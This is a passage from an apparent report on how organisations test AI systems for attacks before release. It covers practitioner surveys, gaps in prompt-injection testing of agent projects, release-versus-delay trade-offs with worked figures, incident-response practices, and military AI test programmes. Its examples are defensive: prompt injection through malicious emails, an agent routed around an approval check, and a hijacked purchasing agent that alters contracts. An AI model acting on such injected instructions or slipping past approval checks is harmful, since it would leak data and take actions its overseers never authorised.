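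The objection about cost is weaker. A permanent team of specialists might cost millions of dollars a year, but the one-week test of the email assistant described earlier needs only a few people and would find many of the easy attacks. An eight-week project could probably fit that in. A company can also reasonably test a system, find a weakness and decide to accept it. The contractor with the exposed API hadn't made that decision, because its engineer didn't know one was needed.

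None of the participants knew of ready-made defensive tools. When the interviewers asked how they would defend a model, several said they would look for a software package or check what their cloud provider offered. This suggests a modest defence, switched on by default in software that teams already use, might do more good than a stronger one they have to find in a research paper.

Mink and colleagues warn that people on Upwork may not represent the profession. Freelancers may also see less of a client's security work than permanent staff do. The 21 interviews provide some evidence of how a company ends up without defences, but they can't show how many companies do or what share test their models.

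### What has changed since

Most of this research predates the spread of assistants and agents built on language models. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) still relied on Boenisch and colleagues, among others, when it described practitioners' awareness as generally low.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) included only 12 professionals, recruited through posters at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a message board for alumni of the researchers' university. The study is therefore older than its February 2026 publication date suggests. Five of the 12 had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. About two-thirds thought security measures would affect a model's accuracy more than its speed or general performance, which fits what Mink and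 colleagues heard.

Kakkad and colleagues also report that people with a background in security were more concerned about adversarial attacks, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. This is plausible, but the evidence is poor because they ran six statistical tests on only 12 people. In the questionnaire as printed, the item they used to measure concern is also about whether machine learning is "essential in today's computer ecosystem", not about attacks. The survey therefore supports few conclusions about the industry.

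A much larger survey suggests rapid improvement. According to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of organisations assess the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. Of all the organisations surveyed, 40% do this periodically, 24% do it once, and about a third have no process for it.

The two percentages come from different groups of people. The newer one is based on 804 responses from 92 countries, which the World Economic Forum collected between August and October 2025. They included 316 heads of information security and 105 chief executives. The previous year's survey, reported in the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025), had only 321 usable responses. If both were random samples and everyone answered the question, the increase of 27 percentage points would have a margin of error of about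 six points, so chance alone can't explain it. But the samples weren't random, and a change in who answered could account for part of the increase, though only a very large change could account for all of it.

Ordinary businesses may be further behind. The UK government's science and technology department (DSIT) carried out its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) between August and December 2025, overlapping with the Forum's survey. According to a summary for businesses, *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26* (2026), only 24% of the businesses taking up AI had security measures in place to manage its risks. The Forum's respondents were mostly senior people with an interest in cybersecurity, and their organisations are presumably better prepared than a typical small firm. The questions also differed, and a company can assess a tool without adding any protection, so the gap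 between 24% and 64% isn't an exact measure of how far behind ordinary businesses are.

The best recent evidence on agents comes from *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026), which examined 157 open-source agent projects on GitHub. Each had at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. The sample included coding tools, personal assistants and programs that operate a web browser. Reviewers read each project's documentation, code, settings and tests, and recorded what the agent could do, which safeguards it had and what its developers had tested.

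In the 148 projects where the model could cause commands to run on the host computer, 93% had some way of approving or authorising actions, and 70% had some form of isolation to limit damage. About 60% of the 157 projects had security or safety tests of some kind, but only eight (5.1%) had tests for prompt injection, jailbreaks or similar attacks.

Safeguards in agents need this kind of test because an agent can often do the same thing in several ways. Dai and colleagues give the example of Google's Gemini CLI, a coding assistant that can act through typed commands, files, a web browser and add-ons. If a developer requires approval for deleting a file through one of these routes, an attacker may be able to make the agent delete it through another. A test that checks only whether the approval box appears will pass even if another route is unprotected.

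Developers may have run attack tests on a public project without publishing them. Large companies such as OpenAI, whose Codex is in the sample, may well keep theirs private. Small projects may rely on the developer of the underlying model, or leave testing to whoever deploys the agent. Dai and colleagues also recorded only whether safeguards and tests existed, not whether they worked. Still, someone who downloads one of these agents will usually find no test of its resistance to prompt injection, and would have to write one.

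### Why a process is not a test

In a World Economic Forum survey, 64% of organisations said they had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools". Such a process need not include attacking the tool, so the figure is compatible with hardly anyone attacking their own models before release. Suppose a company wants to buy the email assistant from earlier sections. Its security department sends the supplier a form asking where it stores data, whether it encrypts the data and who can log in. The supplier gives good answers, and the company approves the purchase. This process could prevent a serious data leak, but it doesn't test how the assistant responds to a malicious email.

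The studies also questioned people in different roles. A head of security may say that the company has an assessment process while a data scientist there says that nobody has ever attacked the model, and both can be telling the truth. Mink and colleagues' participants often had little contact with their security teams, so the two might not know about each other's answers.

Organisations' concerns probably also affect what they check. In a World Economic Forum survey, 34% of respondents named data leaks as their main concern about generative AI, and 29% named attackers' growing capabilities. An organisation that designs its assessment around leaks might look carefully at what employees paste into a chatbot without considering what an attacker could make the chatbot do.

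Even a company that attacks its own system may test it only lightly. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that the field has no agreed scope, structure or criteria for red-teaming, and that many exercises examine only the model and ignore the product around it. It repeats a concern that some red-teaming is done more for show than to reduce risk. Without agreed criteria, a company could truthfully say it had red-teamed its product after either a month of skilled attacks or an afternoon with a list of old jailbreaks.

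It is also unclear whether the eight agent projects with attack tests have faced an adaptive attack. Developers can easily rerun tests stored with a project's code after every change, but these tests are usually fixed, and a fixed set can miss what an adaptive attack would find. The share of projects that have faced an adaptive attack could therefore be below 5%, though some developers may have run one without publishing it.

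Another weakness is that more than a third of the organisations with a process assess a tool only once, before deployment. An assessment of the email assistant goes out of date as soon as the supplier replaces the model or the company lets the assistant send messages without approval. The 40% that repeat their assessments are in a better position, as long as they do so when the system changes and not just on a fixed schedule.

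The increase from 37% to 64% is still meaningful. A company with a process has usually given someone the job of asking questions, which many of Mink and colleagues' participants lacked. It also has a point before deployment when it could require an attack test. Adding a test to an existing approval process is probably much easier than persuading a team with a deadline to accept a new one.

### What the vendors' surveys add

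Companies that sell security products have published more dramatic figures. Apono, which sells software for controlling access, reported survey results on agent projects in 2026. According to 24x7, a trade magazine, 98% of the cybersecurity respondents said that security and data concerns had slowed deployment, added review steps or reduced a project's scope. Apono's chief executive described heads of security as "pressing the brakes".

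If this is right, companies do weigh speed against security, and they often put security first. But the 98% includes any project that gained an extra review step, even if that step took an afternoon. Most of those respondents, 77% of the total, reported moderate slowdowns or added scrutiny. Only 21% reported significant delays or a reduced scope, which is a better measure of how often security seriously changes a plan.

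Apono had a commercial interest in its conclusion that organisations need stronger identity and access controls before they can use agents widely, because it sells such controls. The account of the survey in 24x7 gives no sample size, and every respondent reportedly agreed that attacks on agents would do more damage than traditional cyberattacks. Unanimous agreement on a debatable prediction suggests a small sample, a leading question or a very like-minded group.

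Accenture, a consulting firm that sells security services, reached a gloomier conclusion. Newsbytes.PH's *Only 1 in 10 firms globally ready to face AI-driven cyber threats* reports that Accenture surveyed 2,286 executives in 17 countries for its 2025 study and judged 90% of organisations unprepared to secure their future with AI. The sample is large, but "unprepared" is Accenture's own category and covers a company's whole cybersecurity strategy and technical ability, so a company could assess every AI tool it buys and still be rated unprepared.

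Accenture also worked on the World Economic Forum's report, according to Deccan Herald's *AI is accelerating cybersecurity risks at unprecedented speed*. The partners of the Forum's cybersecurity centre include Fortinet, IBM and Palo Alto Networks, which also sell security products. This is a reason for some caution about the Forum's figures, but less than for Apono's, because the Forum names its partners and the organisations that helped with the survey, and publishes its sample size. Its main finding on assessments is also that customers are improving, which seems less likely to frighten them into buying security products.

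The vendors' surveys are still useful evidence that security staff sometimes delay agents, but they don't show what anyone did with the extra time. Waiting two months for a signature protects a company against prompt injection no better than waiting two days, though spending a week attacking the real product might improve its protection. Security staff can also delay only the projects they know about. Most respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance survey had discovered agents they hadn't known about, and those agents probably hadn't gone through any review before employees started using them.

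## Deciding whether to release, restrict or delay

When testing ends or time runs out, someone has to decide whether to release, restrict or delay the system. A full release gives every intended user every planned feature. A restricted release has fewer users, permissions or tasks. A delay postpones the release while the team tests or repairs the system. A company with 2,000 employees could let the email assistant read and send mail for all of them, let it draft replies but not send them, or wait two months before releasing it.

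A restriction helps only if it takes away something an attacker needs. Limiting the assistant to 50 employees does little to hinder an attacker if all 50 work in the finance department. Removing the assistant's permission to send mail would probably do more good, even if all 2,000 employees used it.

### The case for releasing early

During a delay, people keep using what they have or find a substitute, and either may be worse than the delayed system. If a security company holds back a new malware filter because attackers can sometimes evade it, customers keep the old filter, which may be easier to evade. Employees waiting for an approved email assistant may connect their mailboxes to one that nobody has tested. Anyone deciding whether to release a system should therefore compare the risk of releasing it with the risk of what people will use in the meantime.

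Real use also shows a team how many attacks arrive in a month, which it needs to know to judge a filter. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, recommends that companies release risk-management practices early and iterate on them, because thorough research on AI risks could easily take decades. The argument applies less well to products, since a company can often revise a bad policy before it hurts anyone but can't get leaked data back.

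Competition makes it harder to delay a release. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a six-week delay very substantial because leading US AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has an interest in presenting its delays as a sacrifice, but the point is plausible. Waiting may even leave customers less safe if they move to a less careful rival. But every company can make this argument at the same time, so they may all release early without any of them gaining a lead.

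Defenders have another reason to deploy AI tools quickly. A speaker quoted in GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems* says that if attackers use agents, defenders will have to respond at the same speed with the same tools. This is a strong argument for quickly deploying a tool that sorts security alerts, but a weaker one for a tool that can shut down servers by itself, because an attacker who fooled that tool could use it to cause an outage.

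### The case for waiting

A company benefits from an early release, but people who never chose the product bear part of the risk if it fails. For example, an employee's mailbox contains messages from customers, job applicants and suppliers. None of them agreed to let an AI assistant read their messages, and they can't limit its permissions.

Some weaknesses also take a long time to repair. A company can block a known malicious phrase in a day, but attackers can reword it. Retraining the model takes longer and may create new weaknesses. If customers run the model on their own computers, they have to install the new version themselves, and some won't.

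A successful product can become difficult to withdraw. After a year, the company may have reassigned the staff who used to answer routine emails, and other software may depend on the assistant's output. Switching it off would then stop part of the business, so managers will be tempted to leave it running while engineers look for a fix. A developer that has published its model's weights can't withdraw them at all, because other people have copies.

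These arguments are strongest for systems whose mistakes are hard to undo, and they give little reason to delay an assistant that sorts newsletters into a folder.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a company can release its email assistant now or spend eight weeks testing and repairing it. Each week of delay costs $200,000 in lost benefit, or $1.6 million in total. The extra work would reduce the chance of a serious breach from 10% to 6% a year. A breach would cost the company $30 million and its customers another $20 million.

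Delay pays if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C,

where p₀ and p₁ are the yearly chances of a breach without and with the extra work, L is the loss from a breach and C is the benefit given up. On the company's own loss, the work saves 4% of $30 million, or $1.2 million. That is less than $1.6 million, so the delay doesn't pay within a year. Once the customers' losses count too, it saves 4% of $50 million, or $2 million, and the delay does pay.

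The company could also release the assistant in a restricted form for the eight weeks, perhaps letting it draft messages but not send them. If this keeps half the weekly benefit, the company gives up only $800,000.

| Choice | Benefit given up | Company's expected loss avoided | Everyone's expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release without the extra work | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Eight-week delay | $1.6 million | $1.2 million | $2.0 million |
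| Eight-week restricted release | $0.8 million | $1.2 million | $2.0 million |

The restricted release pays even if the company cares only about its own money.

These sums depend on the company losing the eight weeks' benefit for good, the testing itself costing little, and the restricted assistant being unable to cause a serious breach. The company also treats a 4% chance of losing $30 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $1.2 million, which would be unwise if a $30 million loss would bankrupt it. The table leaves out the breaches that delay prevents while nobody is using the assistant. Counting those over the calendar year raises the company's saving from delay to about $1.48 million, which is still not quite enough to justify the delay.

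If the repairs kept working for two years, they would save the company $2.4 million, enough to justify the delay based on the company's own losses alone. But a supplier may replace the model within months, so it would be risky to rely on savings in the second year.

The most uncertain number is the fall in the chance of a breach, from 10% to 6%. Delay is worth its cost to the company alone if the fall is more than about 5.3 percentage points, and to everyone together if it is more than 3.2. No test described so far could distinguish a fall of three points from one of five. A test measures how often particular attacks succeed, but the yearly chance of a breach also depends on how many people attack, how hard they try and what they find. Restricted release is worth its cost to the company with a fall of only 2.7 points, so it is a safer choice when nobody knows the true number.

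The result also depends on who pays. Delay would be financially worthwhile for the company only if it expected to cover at least half of its customers' $20 million. Liability law can require this in some cases. Amodei argues that AI companies should be responsible for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but thinks liability isn't enough on its own. That seems right here, since a customer whose data leaked may never learn which company's assistant leaked it.

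### Starting with low-risk tasks

Government security agencies favour restriction. In May 2026, Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give agents broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering whether a task needs an agent at all, since a company might do better to drop a low-value process than to automate it.

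The agencies recommend releasing an agent in phases, starting with limited access and autonomy. Its operators would then use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce both. Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

For the email assistant, reversibility mostly depends on what leaves the company, because an employee can delete a bad draft but can't recall a contract sent to an outsider. A sensible order might be to let the assistant sort mail first, then draft replies, then send messages to colleagues, and only later write to outsiders. Before each step, the team should write down which test result would justify granting the new permission and which event would lead it to remove that permission. Otherwise the team will tend to keep adding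 permissions without removing any.

The guidance gives an invented example of how this can go wrong. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and checks its permissions only when it is first deployed. Other agents come to trust what it produces. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the agent uses, and uses the agent's access to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. Limiting the agent to small payments would have reduced the damage even if nobody had noticed the attack.

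The agencies also want a person to approve actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Officials disagree about how much human oversight is needed. At an October 2026 panel reported by MeriTalk, a news site covering US government technology, a Customs and Border Protection adviser said a human always has to be in the loop. An Agriculture Department security lead replied, in effect, that his agency lacked the staff for constant involvement and preferred limited privileges and continuous monitoring. The second view is more realistic for an assistant that handles hundreds of emails a day, although a large payment should still wait for a person's approval.

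Taken literally, the guidance would prevent most companies from using an email assistant, because business mailboxes usually contain sensitive information. It is also somewhat inconsistent, because it limits agents to low-risk tasks but recommends that both several agents and a human approve high-stakes actions, which the limit should already rule out. The agencies may expect to relax the limit later, but the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), still included it when last modified in September.

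The Australian agency similarly advises organisations to give agents that defend networks more autonomy only as confidence and assurance measures mature, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. Defenders could follow this advice and still move quickly, for example by letting an agent investigate alerts immediately while a person decides whether to disconnect a server.

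### What developers have decided

Anthropic has recently both held models back and released one with a known weakness. In November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until its misuse filters improve. These filters are meant to stop people from using a model for purposes such as cyberattacks, so the pause is partly a response to jailbreaks. The pause applies to general release, so restricted access is still possible.

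Amodei also announced that Anthropic had separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without Anthropic's filters, and Anthropic could not withdraw it.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of both decisions. It points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule or can check when training starts. It also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement. The objection about checking is fair, but it applies less to the pause on releases, because anyone can see whether a model is on sale, though outsiders still can't tell when Anthropic would otherwise have released it.

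An earlier delay seems to have involved a greater sacrifice. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic is the only source for that estimate, but a four-month delay in such a competitive market seems more than a gesture.

By contrast, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September despite the prompt injection weakness described in its system card. The model's test results were no worse than those of Claude Opus 5, so withholding it would have left customers with an older model that was no safer overall.

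The two decisions can be consistent. A customer who knows about a prompt injection risk can reduce it by limiting what the assistant may do. When a criminal uses a jailbroken model to help attack someone's computers, the victim has no such control. It is therefore reasonable to demand more evidence before releasing a model whose misuse could seriously harm strangers. The argument isn't perfect, since a prompt injection can also expose other people's letters, and many customers won't read the system card.

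OpenAI both delayed and restricted GPT-6 Astra. According to The Indian Express article *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, the company paused the model's training for just over two weeks and then released it to a limited group of users. A small group is easier to monitor and cut off. Whether the limited release reduces the risk from attackers depends on how carefully the company chooses the users and what they can connect the model to.

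### What has to be ready on release day

However a company releases a system, it should expect some attacks to succeed. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains.

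The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. They define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed. An action caused by a prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor counts as instructed, because an attacker directed it. The practices therefore weren't designed mainly for adversarial attacks, but most of the preparation is the same for both.

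| Stage | The ten practices | Possible use for the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff and organisational readiness | A tested way to stop it sending; a person on call |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors | An alert when it writes to an unfamiliar address |
| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence; 6. Mitigation and shutdown | A saved copy of the malicious email; cancelled mailbox access |
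| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before restarting | A repeat of the attack on the repaired version |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | A notice to everyone whose letters leaked |

The team needs logs that show what the assistant read, which tools it used and what it sent. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices call for time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs and records of actions that the system rejected. Rejected actions matter because an attacker may fail several times before succeeding. The assistant must not be able to edit the logs, or an attacker who controls it could delete the evidence.

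Participants at the May 2026 NIST workshop said ordinary security monitoring may miss a prompt injection, ExecutiveGov reported. On a network monitor, an assistant forwarding a contract can look just like an employee forwarding one. The agencies suggest planting canaries, decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't. A company could put a fake password in a folder the assistant has no reason to open, and set an alarm for any message that contains that password.

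Workshop participants also warned that an AI system may respond differently under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an attack. The log should therefore record which version of the model was running and everything it was reading at the time. This means keeping copies of private mail, which gives thieves another target. The company should decide before release how long to keep those copies and who may read them.

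Good logs can also prevent an unnecessary shutdown. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that an organisation that can't tell how far an incident has spread may have to suspend a whole system. If the logs show that an attacker reached only three mailboxes, the other employees can keep working.

Someone must also be able to switch the assistant off without its cooperation. Cancelling its access to the mail server is more reliable than telling it to stop, since an attacker may be giving it contrary instructions. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies also want shutdown policies for cases where the monitoring fails or someone tampers with it. Some shutdowns need to be automatic, because an agent can send hundreds of messages before a person reads the first alert. But an attacker could set off an automatic shutdown to disrupt the business.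 A partial switch that stops outgoing mail but lets employees search their inboxes would limit the disruption.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version that worked. For an assistant, this includes restoring its settings, add-ons and saved memory as well as the model, because an attacker may have planted lasting instructions in any of them. The practices call for rebuilding from verified copies and checking that the strengthened controls would have caught the original incident. An older model may have weaknesses that the newer one fixed, so the team should test it in advance. A company that rents its model should also ask the supplier how long the old version will remain available.

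Outsiders often find flaws first and need somewhere to report them. The recommended practices include a channel for reports from affected third parties. For a small company, a published email address is enough if someone with the authority to act reads it. The team should agree in advance how to rate a report's severity, or it may spend the first day arguing about whether the flaw is real.

The company then has to decide whom to tell. With ordinary software, researchers commonly give a company a few months to prepare a patch before they publish. This works less well for prompt injection, because there may still be no complete patch by then. Publishing the exact wording of an attack early would help attackers, but the company can usually tell customers immediately which permission to switch off to protect themselves, and publish the details later. The practices also recommend notifying every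 party whose systems an agent compromised, including those that weren't the final target, and informing the public as early as feasible where appropriate.

All this belongs in a written response plan that assigns each decision to someone. Many organisations don't have one that covers AI. In an abstract for NIST's May workshop (NIST, 2026), Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services says organisations are deploying AI systems faster than they are updating their incident response plans. Saul runs the company's customer incident response team, so he sees more customers in trouble than well-prepared ones. Still, NIST plans to update its general incident guide to cover AI, which suggests that companies following the existing guide may have gaps.

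A drill is the best way to find these gaps. The week before release, the team could replay one of its successful test attacks without warning the person on call, and time how long it takes to stop the assistant. If nobody notices for two days, it would be sensible to release the assistant but withhold its permission to send mail until detection improves.

### How slow repair changes the choice

The worked example left out the option of releasing the full assistant now, testing it while customers use it, and installing the repairs when they are ready. The company would give up none of the $200,000 a week. This option is the strongest case for releasing first and fixing later, and it is often the best choice if the repair is quick.

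Suppose the repair again reduces the yearly chance of a breach from 10% to 6%, and the risk is spread evenly over the year. The next table counts everyone's losses over the calendar year and includes the breaches avoided while the assistant is delayed or restricted. Each figure is the gain, minus any benefit given up, compared with releasing the assistant fully and never repairing it.

| Choice | Net gain |
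|---|---|
| Full release, repair after 8 weeks | $1.69 million |
| Restricted release for 8 weeks, then full release | $1.66 million |
| Full release, repair after 26 weeks | $1.00 million |
| Eight-week delay | $0.86 million |
| Full release, repair after 40 weeks | $0.46 million |

Releasing first is slightly better than the restricted release if the repair takes eight weeks, but worse if it takes more than about nine. If the repair takes more than about 30 weeks, releasing first is also worse than delaying. Repair time runs from the release until customers are using the repaired version, so a patch that engineers finish in week eight and customers install in week 20 counts as a 20-week repair.

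Assuming that the risk is spread evenly over time understates the danger to the company, because attacks often increase once a weakness becomes public. Suppose someone publishes a working attack and the chance of a serious breach rises to 1% a week until the company stops it. If that takes one week, the expected loss to the company and its customers is $500,000. If it takes 12 weeks, the chance of a breach is about 11% and the expected loss is $5.7 million. That is far more than the eight-week delay would have cost, so the company should have delayed the release if the extra testing would have found this weakness.

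Delays of this length happen. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) lists gaps of 72 days, 84 days and about four months before incidents involving AI agents were detected, reported or confirmed. Parnes is an executive at a security company. A few bad cases don't show how long a typical response takes, but they do show that the delay can begin well before anyone starts on a repair.

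A company can sometimes limit the loss from an attack before it has finished a repair. If it needs only an hour to remove an email assistant's permission to send mail, it can spend weeks on the new model while customers keep using the assistant's drafts. It should find out before release whether this works, since customers who depend on automatic replies may refuse to give them up. A malware filter may have no equivalent, because it protects no one once it stops judging files. Its maker therefore has a stronger reason to test for longer, or to run the new filter alongside the old one until there is evidence that the new one is safer.

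## Accepting AI systems for military use

The conflict between speed and security is sharpest for armed forces. A fraudster gives up on an AI-enabled system when attacking it costs more than it earns, but an enemy state may spend years trying to fool a single model if that could decide a battle. If a drone crashes behind enemy lines, the enemy may also gain a copy of the model to practise on.

Secrecy makes testing harder. A company can let hundreds of strangers attack its chatbot in a public contest, but an army can't show strangers a classified target recogniser. Outsiders can't check the army's results either.

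Deploying a system late is also dangerous. CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (May 2026) reported from a US-led exercise in Morocco, where an officer said that a decision that might once have taken two or three hours took three minutes. An army that spends another year on tests may meet an enemy who already decides that fast. In the exercise, a person still approved the target, but if the model had been wrong and nobody had noticed, the artillery could have fired on civilians or its own side, causing harm that no later update could undo.

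### From development test to operational test

Suppose the US Army wants a reconnaissance drone with a model that picks out enemy vehicles in video. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War (DoW), starts with developmental testing, in which engineers look for faults while they can still change the design. *DoW Manual 5000.103, Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) has governed the cybersecurity part of this testing since 25 February. It requires testers to be independent of the developers and bars them from dropping a test because they know the system will fail it. It also lets them run a classified bug bounty, which brings in more people to look for flaws without making the system public.

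The manual is much vaguer about attacks on the model. For the supply chain, it tells testers to "evaluate" software and hardware, but for AI it tells them only to "consider" poisoning, model extraction, and "altered analytics and other attacks". A tester could follow that instruction without testing for evasion. A September guidebook on autonomous systems from the Department of Defense (2025) is more explicit, and its methods include adversarial testing and runtime assurance. Runtime assurance usually means monitoring a system as it runs and switching to a safe mode if it misbehaves.

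The drone then needs an authority to operate, a decision by a senior official to accept the cybersecurity risk of using it. The 2026 manual requires this decision before the final review of whether a system is ready for operational testing. The official must see all current cyber test results, but the first authorisation will rest mainly on developmental tests, where attacks on the model are something to "consider".

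For AI-enabled systems, the official can also draw on the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (second version, 14 July 2025). It relies heavily on MITRE's ATLAS catalogue and matches threats to protective measures at each stage of a system's life. Because it is guidance, owners choose the measures they consider appropriate and feasible, and each organisation sets its own tolerance for risk. It doesn't apply to systems already in use, though the department wants owners to use it when they upgrade those systems.

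The guide still requires every AI-enabled system to have an authorisation, and owners must document where they depart from the standard measures and track any risk they haven't dealt with. Some flexibility is sensible, since a tool that sorts mail doesn't need the same protection as a target recogniser. But that flexibility makes an authorisation weak evidence that anyone has tested the model by attacking it.

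The Department of War has announced a new approach to cybersecurity risk with more automation, continuous monitoring and threat-informed testing. It also wants to reuse assessments across systems. Reusing assessments saves time, but an assessment of a drone's model over desert might not hold over snow.

The firmest rule on adversarial attacks is in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which its Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation issued on 9 December 2024. The manual covers operational testing, in which troops use the system in realistic conditions, and live fire testing, which traditionally means shooting at a vehicle to see whether it and its crew survive. For AI-enabled systems, live fire testing must include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction".

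The manual also gives testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, which they would need for a serious adaptive attack. Testers must keep a separate test set that the developers never see, so nobody can train the model to pass the test.

The manual still has gaps. It doesn't set a maximum attack success rate, so two test teams could see the same result and disagree about whether the drone passed. Its glossary defines "extraction" as using AI to retrieve information from data, rather than as an attack on a model. Most importantly, the manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. It would therefore cover the model that recognises vehicles but not a language model that summarises the drone's reports for a commander. An enemy could try prompt injection on the language model by planting text in documents it expects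 the army to capture.

### What GARD produced

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the department's research arm, has been working on attacks of this kind for years. In February 2019 it launched the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme. In its announcement, DARPA (2019) said that existing defences worked only against particular attacks chosen in advance, and that it wanted defences against broad categories of attack.

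GARD's public results are mostly better ways of testing. DARPA's *GARD* lists four:

- Armory, a virtual testbed for repeatable attacks on defences.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for attacking and defending models. It began outside GARD, according to DARPA (2021), and the programme developed it further.
- APRICOT, a dataset for studying physical patches that confuse object detectors.
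- A set of "test dummies" from Google Research, each representing a common approach to building a defence.

DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (March 2024) reported that DARPA had passed defensive tools from GARD to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. None of the four public results is the general defence DARPA hoped for, and the adaptive attacks of 2025 suggest that nobody else has one either. Military buyers can still use the tools to check a supplier's claims.

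### What SABER measures

An attack that works in a virtual testbed may fail against a moving vehicle in dust and poor light. Researchers usually test attacks under far more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield, and DARPA's *SABER* states that nobody has practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings. It concludes that the risks to AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown".

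According to *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), the 24-month programme of that name tests the hypothesis that a red team with the latest physical, cyber, electronic warfare and adversarial AI techniques can assess battlefield systems better than a team without them. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, presented its design to possible contractors on 12 March 2025, and DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) described the programme five days later. The red team practises on two existing kinds of system.

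| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System | Autonomous ground vehicle | Autonomous rotary-wing drone |
| Sensors | Cameras, thermal, GPS, lidar, radar and others | Cameras, with thermal optional |
| What the developers try to raise | Average speed | Share of missions completed |
| What the attackers try to raise or lower | Lower the average speed | Raise the share of missions failed |

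Each exercise lasts nine months, with experiments at the end of months one, three, six and nine. DARPA scores the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C).

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, both rescaled, and the θs are weights that add up to 1. If a vehicle normally averages 20 km/h but averages 8 km/h under attack, P = 0.4. With T = 0.6, C = 0.5 and equal weights, R = 2. DARPA wants R to exceed its value in the first experiment by 10% in the second, 20% in the third and 40% in the fourth.

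The red team could meet the 40% goal without slowing the vehicle further. If it cut T to 0.35 and C to 0.32, R would reach 2.8 while the vehicle still averaged 8 km/h. Faster and cheaper attacks matter in war, but a commander who wants to know how badly an attack could hurt the vehicle needs P on its own. For the drone, the slides confusingly list mission failures as the attackers' measure. If P used the failure rate, a better attack would lower the red team's score, so the formula makes sense only if P uses the share of missions that still succeed.

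SABER also excludes language models. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) limits the exercises to discriminative AI, meaning models that classify or detect things. This limit is a reasonable way to keep a small programme manageable, but the test office's manual has the same gap.

No results appear to be public yet. DARPA's award notice *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists a $3.9 million contract with BAE Systems dated 1 February 2026, and a second DARPA notice lists one for $4.7 million on the same day. If the programme's 24 months started then, it will finish in early 2028.

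### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026) in which he describes military AI as a race that "speed wins". He tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also wants the newest commercial models "deployed within 30 days of public release" and makes this a primary criterion for buying them.

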